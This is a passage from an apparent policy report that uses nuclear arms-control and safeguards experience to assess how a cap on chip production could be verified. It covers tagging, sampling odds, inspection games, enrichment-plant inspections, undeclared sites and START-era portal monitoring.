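If 5 per cent of chips are untagged, the probability of finding at least one in 60 sightings is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 0.95. An inspector who instead measured the total number of chips, with a standard error of 2 per cent, could not reliably detect a 5 per cent excess.

Fetter (1998), in *Future Directions in Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, applied the same formula to warheads in a bunker, where the serial numbers in the state's declaration could serve as tags. If 10 per cent of the warheads are undeclared, a random sample of 30 has a 0.96 probability of including at least one of them. The probability rises to about 0.98 if the bunker holds only 100 warheads, because the sample is then a large share of the total.

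The chance of detecting a violation need not depend on the number of lawful items. In an example from the 1989 paper, a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of spotting any missile there. Four inspections a year would give an 80 per cent chance of discovering the violation within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed.

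All this depends on tags that nobody can copy. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) gives the example of an army with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites and an illegal 10 per cent more. If the tags are only painted numbers, the army can paint the same number on two tanks and keep them at different sites. Inspectors can then detect the cheating only by finding both tanks of a pair. If they checked a tenth of the tanks at two sites every week, they would have about a 50 per cent chance of finding a pair in a year. If the army could not duplicate the tags, they would have a 98 per cent chance of finding an illegal tank after one inspection at one site. Fetter and Garwin suggested using patterns too complex to reproduce, such as flakes of glitter set in epoxy, whose reflections an inspector can photograph and compare.

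The owner must also be unable to move a tag from one item to another, or to fool a remote reader with a signal from a genuine tag somewhere else. A tag on a tank's fender would be useless because a soldier can unbolt the fender, so the 1989 paper recommended the turret. It also said that a tag should reveal nothing beyond what verification needs, which would matter to chipmakers as much as to armies. A later design, the buddy tag, is not attached to the item. The owner keeps a token beside each item and must produce one token per item when inspectors arrive. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the design for limits on warheads.

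Tags can also fail. If one genuine tag in a thousand cannot be read, an inspector who checks 60 lawful items has about a 6 per cent chance of finding an apparent violation, and one who checks 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A cheat might also damage some of his own tags so that inspectors get used to excuses before the first illegal item appears. One untagged item proves a violation only if missing tags are extremely rare among lawful items.

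The weakest assumption is that the sample is random. Suppose that five items in every 100 are untagged, but the state keeps four of the five in a building hidden from inspectors. Only one of the 96 items within the inspectors' reach is then untagged, and 60 sightings find it with a probability of about 0.47. If all five are in the hidden building, the probability is zero for any number of sightings. Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags cannot reveal a hidden stockpile. They argued that tags make one expensive, because the state cannot bring untagged weapons into any plant, depot or test range that inspectors visit, so it has to build a second set of facilities and keep their staff quiet.

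That argument should apply to large machines that need regular servicing, since a secret fab would need its own engineers and spare parts. But a state under a cap lawfully has both. Fetter and Garwin made the same point about tanks. An army that hides extra tanks can train its crews on the permitted ones, whereas under a complete ban it would have nothing to train on. With tags, evidence of a violation is as clear under a cap as under a ban, but the capped state still has a working industry that can supply a hidden one.

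Even with good tags, inspectors would probably never see an untagged missile, because a state that had one at a site would delay or refuse the visit. Fetter and Garwin warned that once a treaty uses tags, other governments may come to accept only a missing tag as proof of a violation. The inspecting side would usually have to act on a refusal instead, under a clause like Article 15 of the Quadripartite Agreement.

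### Inspection games

The formulas above treat violations as randomly placed, but a state that means to cheat will study the inspectors' habits and put its violation where they seldom go. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) models verification by combining statistics with non-cooperative game theory, in which each player chooses the best reply to what the other may do.

A small example shows how such a game works. There are 100 sites, and inspectors can visit 20. If they publish a fixed list, a cheat uses one of the other 80 and is safe. If they draw 20 at random, every site carries a 20 per cent risk and the cheat gains nothing by choosing carefully. Let *b* be what he gains from a violation that nobody detects, *c* what he loses if they catch him, and *p* the chance of that. Cheating pays only if

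(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*

which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*). If being caught costs four times as much as the violation is worth, a 20 per cent chance of detection is just enough to remove the incentive. Inspectors can therefore deter a violation that they would probably miss, and Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, described the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

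If inspections are costly, inspectors who expect a state to comply are tempted to save money by not inspecting, and the state is then tempted to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows how the inspector can do better by announcing a strategy in advance and committing to it. In the example, the inspector would publish the inspection rate but keep the list of sites secret. A treaty with a fixed inspection quota and a guaranteed budget provides such a commitment.

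Researchers have applied these models to nuclear plants. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) looked for the best way to spend a limited inspection budget, using a centrifuge enrichment plant as their example. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, a report from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, treats a series of material balances as a game between operator and inspector. In the simplest version of the game, it does not matter how soon the inspector detects a loss. An annual cap on chip production would resemble that version if the parties cared only about the year's total.

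A moderate penalty deters large violations of a cap but leaves small ones attractive, because a state can choose the size of the violation as well as the place. In the earlier example, the limit was 100,000 wafers and the alarm was set at 103,290. If the state gains one unit for each extra wafer when there is no alarm, and loses 5,000 units when there is one, whether or not it has cheated, it does best on average by making about 1,400 extra wafers. That sets off the alarm in only 17 per cent of years. An excess of 6,580 wafers would not be worthwhile, since the alarm would almost certainly go off. To make even the smallest overrun unprofitable, the penalty would have to be more than 18,000 units. These payoffs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much.

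### How much excess would matter

Whether a small overrun is tolerable depends on what a state could do with it. In nuclear safeguards, a significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, which could give a state its first bomb. That amount is equally dangerous whether it comes from a plant that handles 80 kilograms or one that handles 8 tonnes.

Fetter and Garwin reported general agreement that, between two states that both keep large arsenals, a hidden stock would have to be a sizable fraction of the permitted one before it had military significance. Others distrusted this reasoning. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a critical account of US arms control policy, listed the idea that secret gains would be insignificant among the assumptions behind relaxed verification standards in the SALT era, when the United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated limits on strategic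 weapons.

Reductions make a given error more serious. Fetter reported that the CIA put the Russian arsenal in 1992 at 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. An error of that size, about 17 per cent, hardly affected the balance, because each side had far more weapons than it needed to retaliate. If two states have 10,000 warheads each, a surprise attack that destroys nine-tenths of one arsenal leaves 1,000. If they have 200 each, the same attack leaves 20, and an attacker that secretly had 17 per cent more warheads might reduce the 20 to very few. If no warheads are permitted, a state that hid even a handful would have a monopoly.

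Hidden weapons are also unlikely to stay a constant percentage of the limit, because warheads that a state hid before a treaty do not disappear as the limit comes down. A thousand of them equal about 3 per cent of a stockpile of 30,000 but 100 per cent of a permitted stockpile of 1,000. Declared weapons get easier to check at low numbers because there are fewer of them, but the difficulty lies in the undeclared ones. Hidden lithography machines would also matter more under a lower cap. Five of them would add 5 per cent to a permitted 100 and 50 per cent to a permitted ten.

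When states have large numbers of chips, secretly making more mainly gives a state a lead in time. Suppose that two states each add 100,000 wafers' worth of chips a year and that one secretly adds 6,580 more. After five years, the cheater has a stock that the other state will need about four more months to reach. A cap slows growth, so the same percentage of cheating gives a longer lead than it would without one. If computing power were doubling every year without a cap, a 6.6 per cent advantage would be worth only about a month.

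Four months might or might not matter, and the excess is large in absolute terms. At roughly 60 big processors to a wafer, before defective ones are discarded, 6,580 wafers a year would yield nearly 400,000 chips. But the state could lawfully make about six million chips a year and use as many as it liked for a single project. It is hard to think of anything it could do with the illegal chips that it could not already do with the legal ones. This is the main reason a high cap can tolerate measurement errors that would be unacceptable in a search for one bomb's worth of plutonium.

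That would change if the purpose of the cap were to keep both states below some dangerous capability. If the limit were just under the amount needed for that capability, a small excess would be enough to reach it, and the parties would need something like a significant quantity for chips. They could then divide the excess that matters by 3.29 to find the largest standard error they can accept. If an excess of 10,000 wafers matters, the standard error can be about 3,000 wafers, or 3 per cent of the cap. If 1,000 matters, it can be only about 300, or 0.3 per cent, which is the accuracy the IAEA expects from a factory making uranium fuel.

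## The inspection record of ABACC, Euratom and the IAEA

Centrifuge enrichment plants are among the harder sites to inspect, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. The operator heats uranium hexafluoride until it turns to gas, then feeds it into centrifuges, which are upright cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves outward, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge passes the richer gas to the next in a linked group called a cascade. Natural uranium, which contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, enters the cascade. Enriched uranium for reactor fuel comes out at one end and depleted uranium, known as tails, at the other.

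*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) lists three kinds of cheating that the IAEA has to detect at these plants. The operator might remove some of the declared uranium, feed in undeclared uranium and take away the product at ordinary enrichment, or enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum, perhaps to weapons grade. The second, undeclared production, is the closest thing in nuclear safeguards to exceeding a cap on chip production, because the product is ordinary fuel that the state could lawfully have made if it had declared it.

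### Checking the design

Verification starts before any uranium is on the site. A state must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, inspectors may visit before the operator pours any concrete. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans, trace the pipework and look for anything the plans do not show, such as a spare valve that someone could use to draw off gas. They also check the plant's capacity and keep a list of its essential equipment, including centrifuges, vacuum pumps and special power supplies. The IAEA treats the plant as able to operate until its inspectors confirm that this equipment is gone or unusable.

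Inspectors learn from this work roughly how much the plant could make and where uranium can get in and out. The estimate of capacity would be just as valid under a cap. The search for undeclared valves does depend on a baseline of zero, because the state has declared its design to be complete, but this baseline is separate from the zero in the treaty.

### Weighing and assay

Uranium hexafluoride travels in steel cylinders, the largest of which hold about 12 tonnes. The inspector picks cylinders at random from the operator's list, weighs each one and subtracts its empty weight. The most accurate scale is usually the operator's, so the inspector uses it and tests it with standard weights kept under seal at the plant.

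The inspector also needs to know what is inside the cylinder. A hand-held detector picks up radiation from uranium-235 through the steel and gives a rough enrichment figure on the spot. She sends a small sample to a laboratory for an accurate figure. The quick test can expose an empty cylinder that the operator has presented as full, but only the laboratory is likely to notice if he removes a very small amount from every cylinder.

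The IAEA then draws up one balance for all uranium and another for uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of uranium at 0.71 per cent and sends out 100 tonnes of product at 4.4 per cent and 900 tonnes of tails at 0.3 per cent. The uranium-235 comes to 7.1 tonnes on each side:

1,000 × 0.0071 = 100 × 0.044 + 900 × 0.003

If the operator stole two tonnes of product and replaced them with two tonnes of tails from an unrecorded store, the total weight would still balance. But 82 kilograms of uranium-235 would be missing, slightly more than a significant quantity. The IAEA's standard error for enrichment plants is 0.2 per cent, or about 14 kilograms here, so inspectors would very probably detect the loss.

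Stopping a centrifuge plant is expensive, so the yearly inventory is taken while gas is still flowing through it. Inspectors may watch the operator disconnect the cylinders in use and replace them with ones they have already verified. Some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, where it is hard to measure. Between inventories, inspectors usually visit once a month. They aim to have every receipt and shipment available for checking and to verify at least a fifth of this material, chosen at random.

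A good material balance supports the conclusion that no declared uranium has gone missing, whatever the legal limit. It cannot reveal undeclared production, because the operator leaves both the secret feed and the secret product out of his books, so the recorded feed and product still match.

At some plants, inspectors therefore also compare the declared output with what the machines could have produced. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. If a plant can perform 500 tonnes of separative work a year and its declared output needed only 400, some machines may have stood idle or made undeclared material. Inspectors can make this comparison without a zero baseline, but they cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

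### Seals, cameras and the mailbox

Once the inspector has measured a cylinder, she can seal it. If the seal is intact at her next visit, she can spend her time on the cylinders without seals. Cameras may record the stations where the operator connects cylinders to the cascades. Seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, which is useful for both permitted and forbidden items, whatever limit the treaty sets. They do not help with a cylinder the operator has kept away from her.

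Monthly visits give a dishonest operator time to alter his records, so the IAEA uses an arrangement called a mailbox. The operator enters each cylinder in a computer record within about a day of filling or disconnecting it, and he cannot change the entry afterwards. He then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and check some of the entries against the cylinders. Because the operator makes his entries before he knows which cylinders they will choose, a small sample can test the whole declared flow. The method does not require a zero baseline. The IAEA has also used it in a nuclear-weapon state, in a trial at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the United States was diluting highly enriched uranium.

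### Entering the cascade hall

Inspectors can do most of this without seeing a centrifuge. Governments and companies guard the machines for commercial reasons and because seeing one might help another country build its own. For more than a decade, states and inspectorates disagreed about whether inspectors should enter the cascade hall. The countries with centrifuge technology, the IAEA and Euratom worked out a common approach in the early 1980s, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six countries were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany.

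Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used released government documents to show that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands struggled to agree on a common position on safeguards, even though they ran a joint enrichment project. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would conclude their own inspection arrangement for the plant at Almelo. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator recalled being involved in negotiations over the Hexapartite project in 1985.

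The compromise was limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the hall a few times a year without warning, and the operator has to let them in within about two hours. That is enough time to put away sensitive documents and parts, but rebuilding the pipework would be very hard. The inspectors follow an agreed route, compare the pipes with the plans, and look for extra places to feed in or withdraw gas. They also measure radiation from the pipes that carry enriched gas away, to confirm that the gas is not highly enriched. The Capenhurst enrichment plant in England once had a permanent monitor for this purpose, but by 2019 the plant had removed it and was waiting for a replacement.

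A few visits a year may not be enough at a large enrichment plant. Goldston and colleagues modelled one that could fuel about 30 reactors and had eight units of ten cascades each. In their scenario, the operator repipes one unit so that nine cascades enrich uranium from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent and the tenth enriches it to 94 per cent. With ten days' output of ordinary fuel in stock and the other seven units still running, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in a month. Repiping would take additional time, and the calculation is only a rough guide to the danger, but a monthly inspection could easily come too late.

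One proposal was to use unattended instruments to measure the enrichment of gas in the main pipes and the weight of the cylinders in use. An operator could get around these by announcing that a unit was closed for maintenance. The proposal therefore included sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride meets moist air, as it would if someone cut into the pipes. The sensors would need an extremely low false-alarm rate, because each alarm could lead to a surprise visit.

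Finding uranium enriched to 60 per cent in a single pipe would be enough to show a violation, because a fuel plant is not allowed any uranium at that level. A reading of 4 per cent shows only that the plant is making fuel. Comparing the pipes with the plant's plans is more widely useful, because it would reveal an unannounced expansion under any kind of agreement.

### Swipe samples

The inspector also takes swipe samples with a cotton cloth. If even a little uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, which settle on floors and equipment and are hard to clean away completely. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains billions of uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure its enrichment.

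Measuring particles one at a time makes the method very sensitive. If a cloth picked up 10,000 equal particles at 4 per cent enrichment and one at 90 per cent, the average would be an unsuspicious 4.01 per cent, but individual measurement would clearly show the particle at 90 per cent. The IAEA has taken swipes in cascade halls since 1996 to look for enrichment above the declared level.

Swipes depend on a zero baseline more than any other technique at the plant, because they show what kind of uranium was present but are a poor guide to how much. An inspector who found a thousand more particles enriched to 4 per cent would still not know whether the plant had made 100 tonnes of fuel that year or 200.

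Analysts in Vienna compare the laboratory results with the balances, the operator's records and the camera images. They also check whether the material unaccounted for shows a trend over several years, which may point to a slow theft. If they can explain everything they find, the IAEA reports that it found no indication that the state had diverted declared material.

### The common accounting system in Argentina and Brazil

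ABACC reaches its conclusions in much the same way. Each operator in Argentina and Brazil records its stocks of nuclear material and every change in them, and reports to its national nuclear authority. The authorities pass the accounts to ABACC, which checks them against its own inspections and sends them on to the IAEA. The two countries first had to make their national systems compatible. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap (*ABACC to the future*, 2022) that a working group had met monthly from the mid-1980s, alternating between the countries, to design what one of them called "a sort of mini-IAEA".

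ABACC is small, with a budget of about $5 million a year when Dunlap wrote, which Argentina and Brazil shared equally. Its inspectors regularly work in their own countries' nuclear industries and work for ABACC only during inspections. They therefore tend to know the technology well, whereas an IAEA inspector may be less familiar with a particular type of plant. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so each country's scientists may analyse samples from the other. In 2004 the IAEA adopted ABACC's system for auditing accounts in joint inspections, according to ABACC.

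ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 76 facilities under safeguards, 100 inspectors and 47 cameras. The material they watched over came to 4,655 significant quantities. Inspectors made 112 inspections and 61 visits to check design information that year:

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and design visits | 91 | 82 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 1.7 | 4.7 |

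Brazil's centrifuge plants are among the sites that ABACC watches most closely, which helps explain the difference in effort. The 543 inspector-days were well below the 889 that Dunlap gives for 2020, when there were about as many visits, though the two figures may not cover the same activities. In 2020 inspectors also took 650 measurements with radiation instruments, made 177 weighing tests and collected 34 samples, so they used the quick method far more often than the slow one. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) says its inspections included unannounced ones and random ones at short notice.

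ABACC found no evidence that Brazil or Argentina broke its commitments in 2024, and it has not publicly reported a violation in any other year. Its inspectors may have had nothing to find. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) draws on archives and interviews to describe the secret nuclear programmes both countries once had. Brazil's ran from 1979 to 1990 and included an air force project that studied nuclear explosives. Argentine officers made a less organised attempt to get a plutonium bomb between 1975 and 1983. Both efforts ended before ABACC's first inspection, so its record shows that two willing states can keep each other's accounts in order, but not how well the system would detect a state that was hiding something.

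### The screens at Resende

Even these two states did not want to show each other or the IAEA everything. In 2004, as Brazil prepared to start its enrichment plant at Resende, it put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. Brazil's navy had developed the machines, and the government said it was protecting industrial secrets. Inspectors had already accepted panels at the navy's smaller plant at Aramar. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA compromised late that year. The centrifuges stayed hidden, but the inspectors got a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around them.

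Inspectors can treat a screened area as a closed box, measuring the uranium that enters and leaves and checking the pipes that cross the boundary. If the amounts of total uranium and uranium-235 agree, no significant amount of declared material has stayed behind or left by another route. Swipe samples and pipe measurements can still reveal high enrichment, and surprise visits make it risky to connect an extra pipe. The detailed terms are confidential, as they usually are for individual plants, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the checks are.

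The panels prevent inspectors from counting the centrifuges and independently estimating their capacity. This makes undeclared production harder to rule out, because the centrifuges may have more capacity than Brazil has declared. The IAEA advises operators to consider covers only where restricting inspectors' access to a location would not protect the secret well enough. At Resende the loss of information was acceptable because the main concern was weapons-grade uranium, which inspectors could look for at the boundary. If Brazil had agreed to a limit on its enrichment capacity, the panels would have hidden the centrifuges that inspectors needed to count.

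Cooperation continued despite the dispute. ABACC describes a course for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. The second part was at Resende.

### Euratom and civil plants in nuclear-weapon states

Euratom inspects much larger plants, including enrichment plants in the Netherlands, Germany and France, the French reprocessing plant at La Hague and, until 2020, the British sites at Capenhurst and Sellafield. The European Commission can punish a company directly for breaking the accounting rules, even if nobody suspects its country of building a bomb. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels in Lingen, under administration for four months after enriched uranium had gone to the United States without a proper entry in the books.

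The problems at Sellafield were more difficult. In 2004 the Commission ordered Britain to deal with an old storage pond where high radiation and cloudy water kept inspectors from verifying the nuclear material. The following year the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel into a sealed cell over about eight months. The liquid contained roughly 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

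Accountancy helped to find the leak, because a discrepancy in the plant's accounts had led staff to look inside the cell with a camera. But the discovery took much longer than the one to three months in which a prepared state could turn spent fuel into bomb components. Nobody had stolen anything, and the liquid was too radioactive to carry away. Still, a diversion on that scale might have gone unnoticed for just as long if the material balance had been the only safeguard. Even if Euratom had detected one, it could have found only a departure from declared use, because Britain had not given up nuclear weapons.

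Since Britain left Euratom, its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has done the safeguards inspections that Euratom used to do. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* describes inspections that check whether a plant matches its declared design and whether its systems for measuring and tracking material work properly. China has opened some civil sites to the IAEA, including a centrifuge plant that Russia supplied.

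These civil plants are probably a better precedent for a capped industry than anything in Argentina or Brazil, because inspectors there have no access to the host countries' military sites.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

Nearly all of these methods begin with a place that the state has declared, a weakness that was known from the start. In 1946 an American board of consultants warned that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments otherwise remained free to develop atomic energy as they liked (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

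Iraq had accepted full safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors and found it all present. Scientists in other buildings there, which Iraq had not declared as nuclear facilities, were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method used large magnets to separate the isotopes, and Iraq was building a production plant for it at Tarmiya. The programme used uranium that Iraq had not declared, so no material balance could show anything missing.

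The IAEA learned how large Iraq's nuclear programme was only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search the country. The inspectors used intelligence from governments, captured documents and swipe samples to find sites and equipment that Iraq had tried to hide.

Iraq had also cheated on a small scale at a declared facility, irradiating undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor and separating a few grams of plutonium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began planning to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb between two inspections. All the fuel was still there when inspectors came that November, and the war later interrupted the plan. Correct accounts at the declared facilities had therefore been poor evidence of what Iraq was doing elsewhere and of what it intended to do next.

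### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded first by taking swipe samples at declared sites under its existing authority. Then, in May 1997, its Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to adopt alongside their safeguards agreements. PNNL traces the protocol to events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so inspectors had to work out from old operating records how much highly enriched uranium it had produced in total.

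Besides nuclear material, a state with the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the use of every building on a nuclear site, and the factories that make centrifuge parts and other specified equipment. The declaration covers much of the industry that a secret programme would draw on.

Inspectors can also go to more places. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice if they are already there, and can visit other declared locations at a day's notice. They may ask to take swipe samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for instance by allowing samples nearby. It may still cover secret equipment or keep inspectors away from sensitive areas, as long as the inspectors can answer the question they came to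 answer.

Where the protocol is in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, which is that it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. It had drawn this conclusion for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

Argentina and Brazil have not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA's conclusions about them cover only declared material. ABACC's mandate does not cover undeclared activities either, though Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* describes a proposal to extend it to include them.

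Brazil has treated ABACC as a substitute for the Additional Protocol at least once. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but agreed to accept regional safeguards in the meantime. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, reports that Brazil's foreign ministry called ABACC an alternative criterion. Other experts thought the wording showed that the group expected Brazil and Argentina to sign the protocol eventually.

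States with nuclear weapons have accepted versions of the protocol that suit them. Kassenova explains that under its version, India provides information only on nuclear exports and gives inspectors none of the additional access. The preamble to Britain's version, published by the UK Government (2024), calls for the minimum frequency and intensity of activities consistent with strengthening safeguards, and for the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The United States and China would negotiate from similar positions, so an agreement called a protocol could contain very little.

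### Traces that contradicted a declaration

Inspectors have no records to check at a secret site, so they have to look for physical traces. An early example was in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took swipes in its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and analysed samples of the plutonium and the waste.

Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium by about 5 per cent a year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples had several different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

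That disproved the declaration, but it did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it believed North Korea had hidden waste, which might have answered the question. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. If North Korea had been under a cap on plutonium instead of a safeguards agreement, the swipes would have proved that its account was false without showing that it had exceeded the limit.

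South Korea's case involved a far smaller amount. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made about 0.2 grams, enriched to around 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. Swipe samples from another South Korean site had already revealed particles from an unreported plutonium experiment in the early 1980s. The quantities were too small to be of use in a weapon, and the Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. Under a production cap, an overrun that small would be impossible to distinguish from measurement error.

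A trace can also have an innocent explanation. In 2007 and 2008 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium at Egypt's nuclear research centre at Inshas. Egypt said it believed the particles had arrived on contaminated containers for imported medical and industrial isotopes. In 2009 the IAEA reported that it had no evidence against this explanation but had not yet identified the particles' source. In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA traced most of the highly enriched particles it first found to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

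To test such an explanation, laboratories measure the proportions of the rarer isotopes uranium-234 and uranium-236 as well as the enrichment level. These proportions vary with the ore, the enrichment process and whether the uranium has been in a reactor. Analysts can compare them with samples from the supposed source if the country that owns it agrees to provide samples. The comparison with Pakistani parts took about two years.

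## The record of treaties that cap weapons

The United States and Russia have more experience than any other pair of rivals in checking limits on weapons that both meant to keep, in their case long-range nuclear missiles. Neither took the other's word, and inspectors under a US–China cap on chip production would be in a similar position.

Governments had tried caps before with almost no checking. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, blamed the failure of the naval treaties between the world wars partly on tonnage limits that could not be reliably verified. Germany, for example, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, the agreed maximum, and built it at more than 41,000. Other navies had no way to weigh the ship, although they could easily count how many battleships Germany had.

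### Limits that satellites could check

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to US–Soviet agreements in 1972 and 1979. Neither side would admit inspectors, so each relied on its national technical means, chiefly satellites and radar. Satellites could photograph silos, which took months to dig, but not missiles inside factories. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, instead of trying to count every missile or warhead. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide forces from them.

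SALT II, the 1979 treaty that never entered into force, would have initially capped each side at 2,400 launchers and bombers, with lower limits within that total for certain types. Each side would have had to tell apart similar weapons that fell under different limits, such as bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles and bombers that could not. The parties therefore agreed to build such weapons with differences that the other side could observe from a distance (Woolf, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*).

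A cap also needs a definition of what it counts. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define a deployed warhead. Each government declared a number by its own method, and neither could confirm the other's. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, contained 124 definitions, according to *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014). Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, recalls that even "missile" was unexpectedly hard to define. The parties settled on three definitions, depending on how a side maintained, stored and transported the missile.

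### A ban and a cap on similar missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I limited each side to a total of 1,600 longer-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 6,000 warheads. Some of the banned missiles were very similar to some of the capped ones, and one Soviet factory made both kinds, so comparing the two treaties is close to a controlled comparison of a ban with a cap.

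Under the INF Treaty, inspectors confirmed the initial stocks, watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991, and checked that the old bases stayed empty. Any banned missile found afterwards would have been a violation.

START I inspectors had to keep an account of missiles that remained in service. For mobile missiles, which move on trucks or trains and are hard to count from space, the account works much like a material balance:

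missiles now = missiles at the start + new missiles − missiles destroyed or launched

If a state began with 300 missiles, built 40 and eliminated 25, it should have 315. START I provided a separate check on each of these numbers. Inspectors visited every declared site early on to confirm the starting count, monitored the factory gate to count new missiles, and could inspect the remains of eliminated ones. Missiles come in whole units, so counting them involved none of the measurement error that arises when measuring plutonium at a plant. The starting count was the weak point, because the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty, and any hidden missiles would have been left out.

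START I also capped spare mobile missiles at 250, because a state could load them onto launchers in a crisis. The cap limited how large a breakout could be, but did not prevent one.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union assembled its mobile missiles at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. From 1988, up to 30 American monitors at a time lived beside the plant. Portal monitoring relied on a fence around the site and a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited missile stage. Scales and other measuring devices at the gate showed whether a vehicle could be carrying one. Ifft reports that the monitors inspected more than 100,000 road vehicles and 11,000 railcars over 21 years, which is about 14 a day. Few held missiles, and by the end, months could pass without one.

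The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a missile with three warheads. The factory that made it went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one warhead, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and both missiles left the plant sealed in launch canisters. A canister on a railcar was therefore not evidence of a violation, even though the treaty allowed no SS-20s.

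American monitors needed a way to tell the two missiles apart without learning more than necessary about the SS-25. The treaty let them look inside a few canisters each year. The monitors also installed an X-ray machine to scan the second stage, which differed in size between the two missiles. In 1990, during a dispute over the machine, the Soviet side sent out several missiles unscanned. At the bases, inspectors could hold neutron detectors against a canister, because three warheads give a different radiation pattern from one. The Soviet Union also had to move SS-25s into the open on request so that satellites could see them.

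After START I entered into force, monitors at the same gate also verified a cap. They had been checking that no banned missiles left the plant, and now they also counted the permitted ones. Portal monitoring can verify both a ban and a cap, as long as the plant has no other exit and the state has no other plant making the missiles.

The arrangement had to be reciprocal. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet monitors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. The United States had no mobile missiles in service of the kind START I covered, so it classed its silo-based Peacekeeper as a mobile type and opened the plant that made the missile's first stage to monitoring. Monitoring had ended in both countries by the end of 2009, when START I expired.

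### How New START worked

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more. The third limit kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers.

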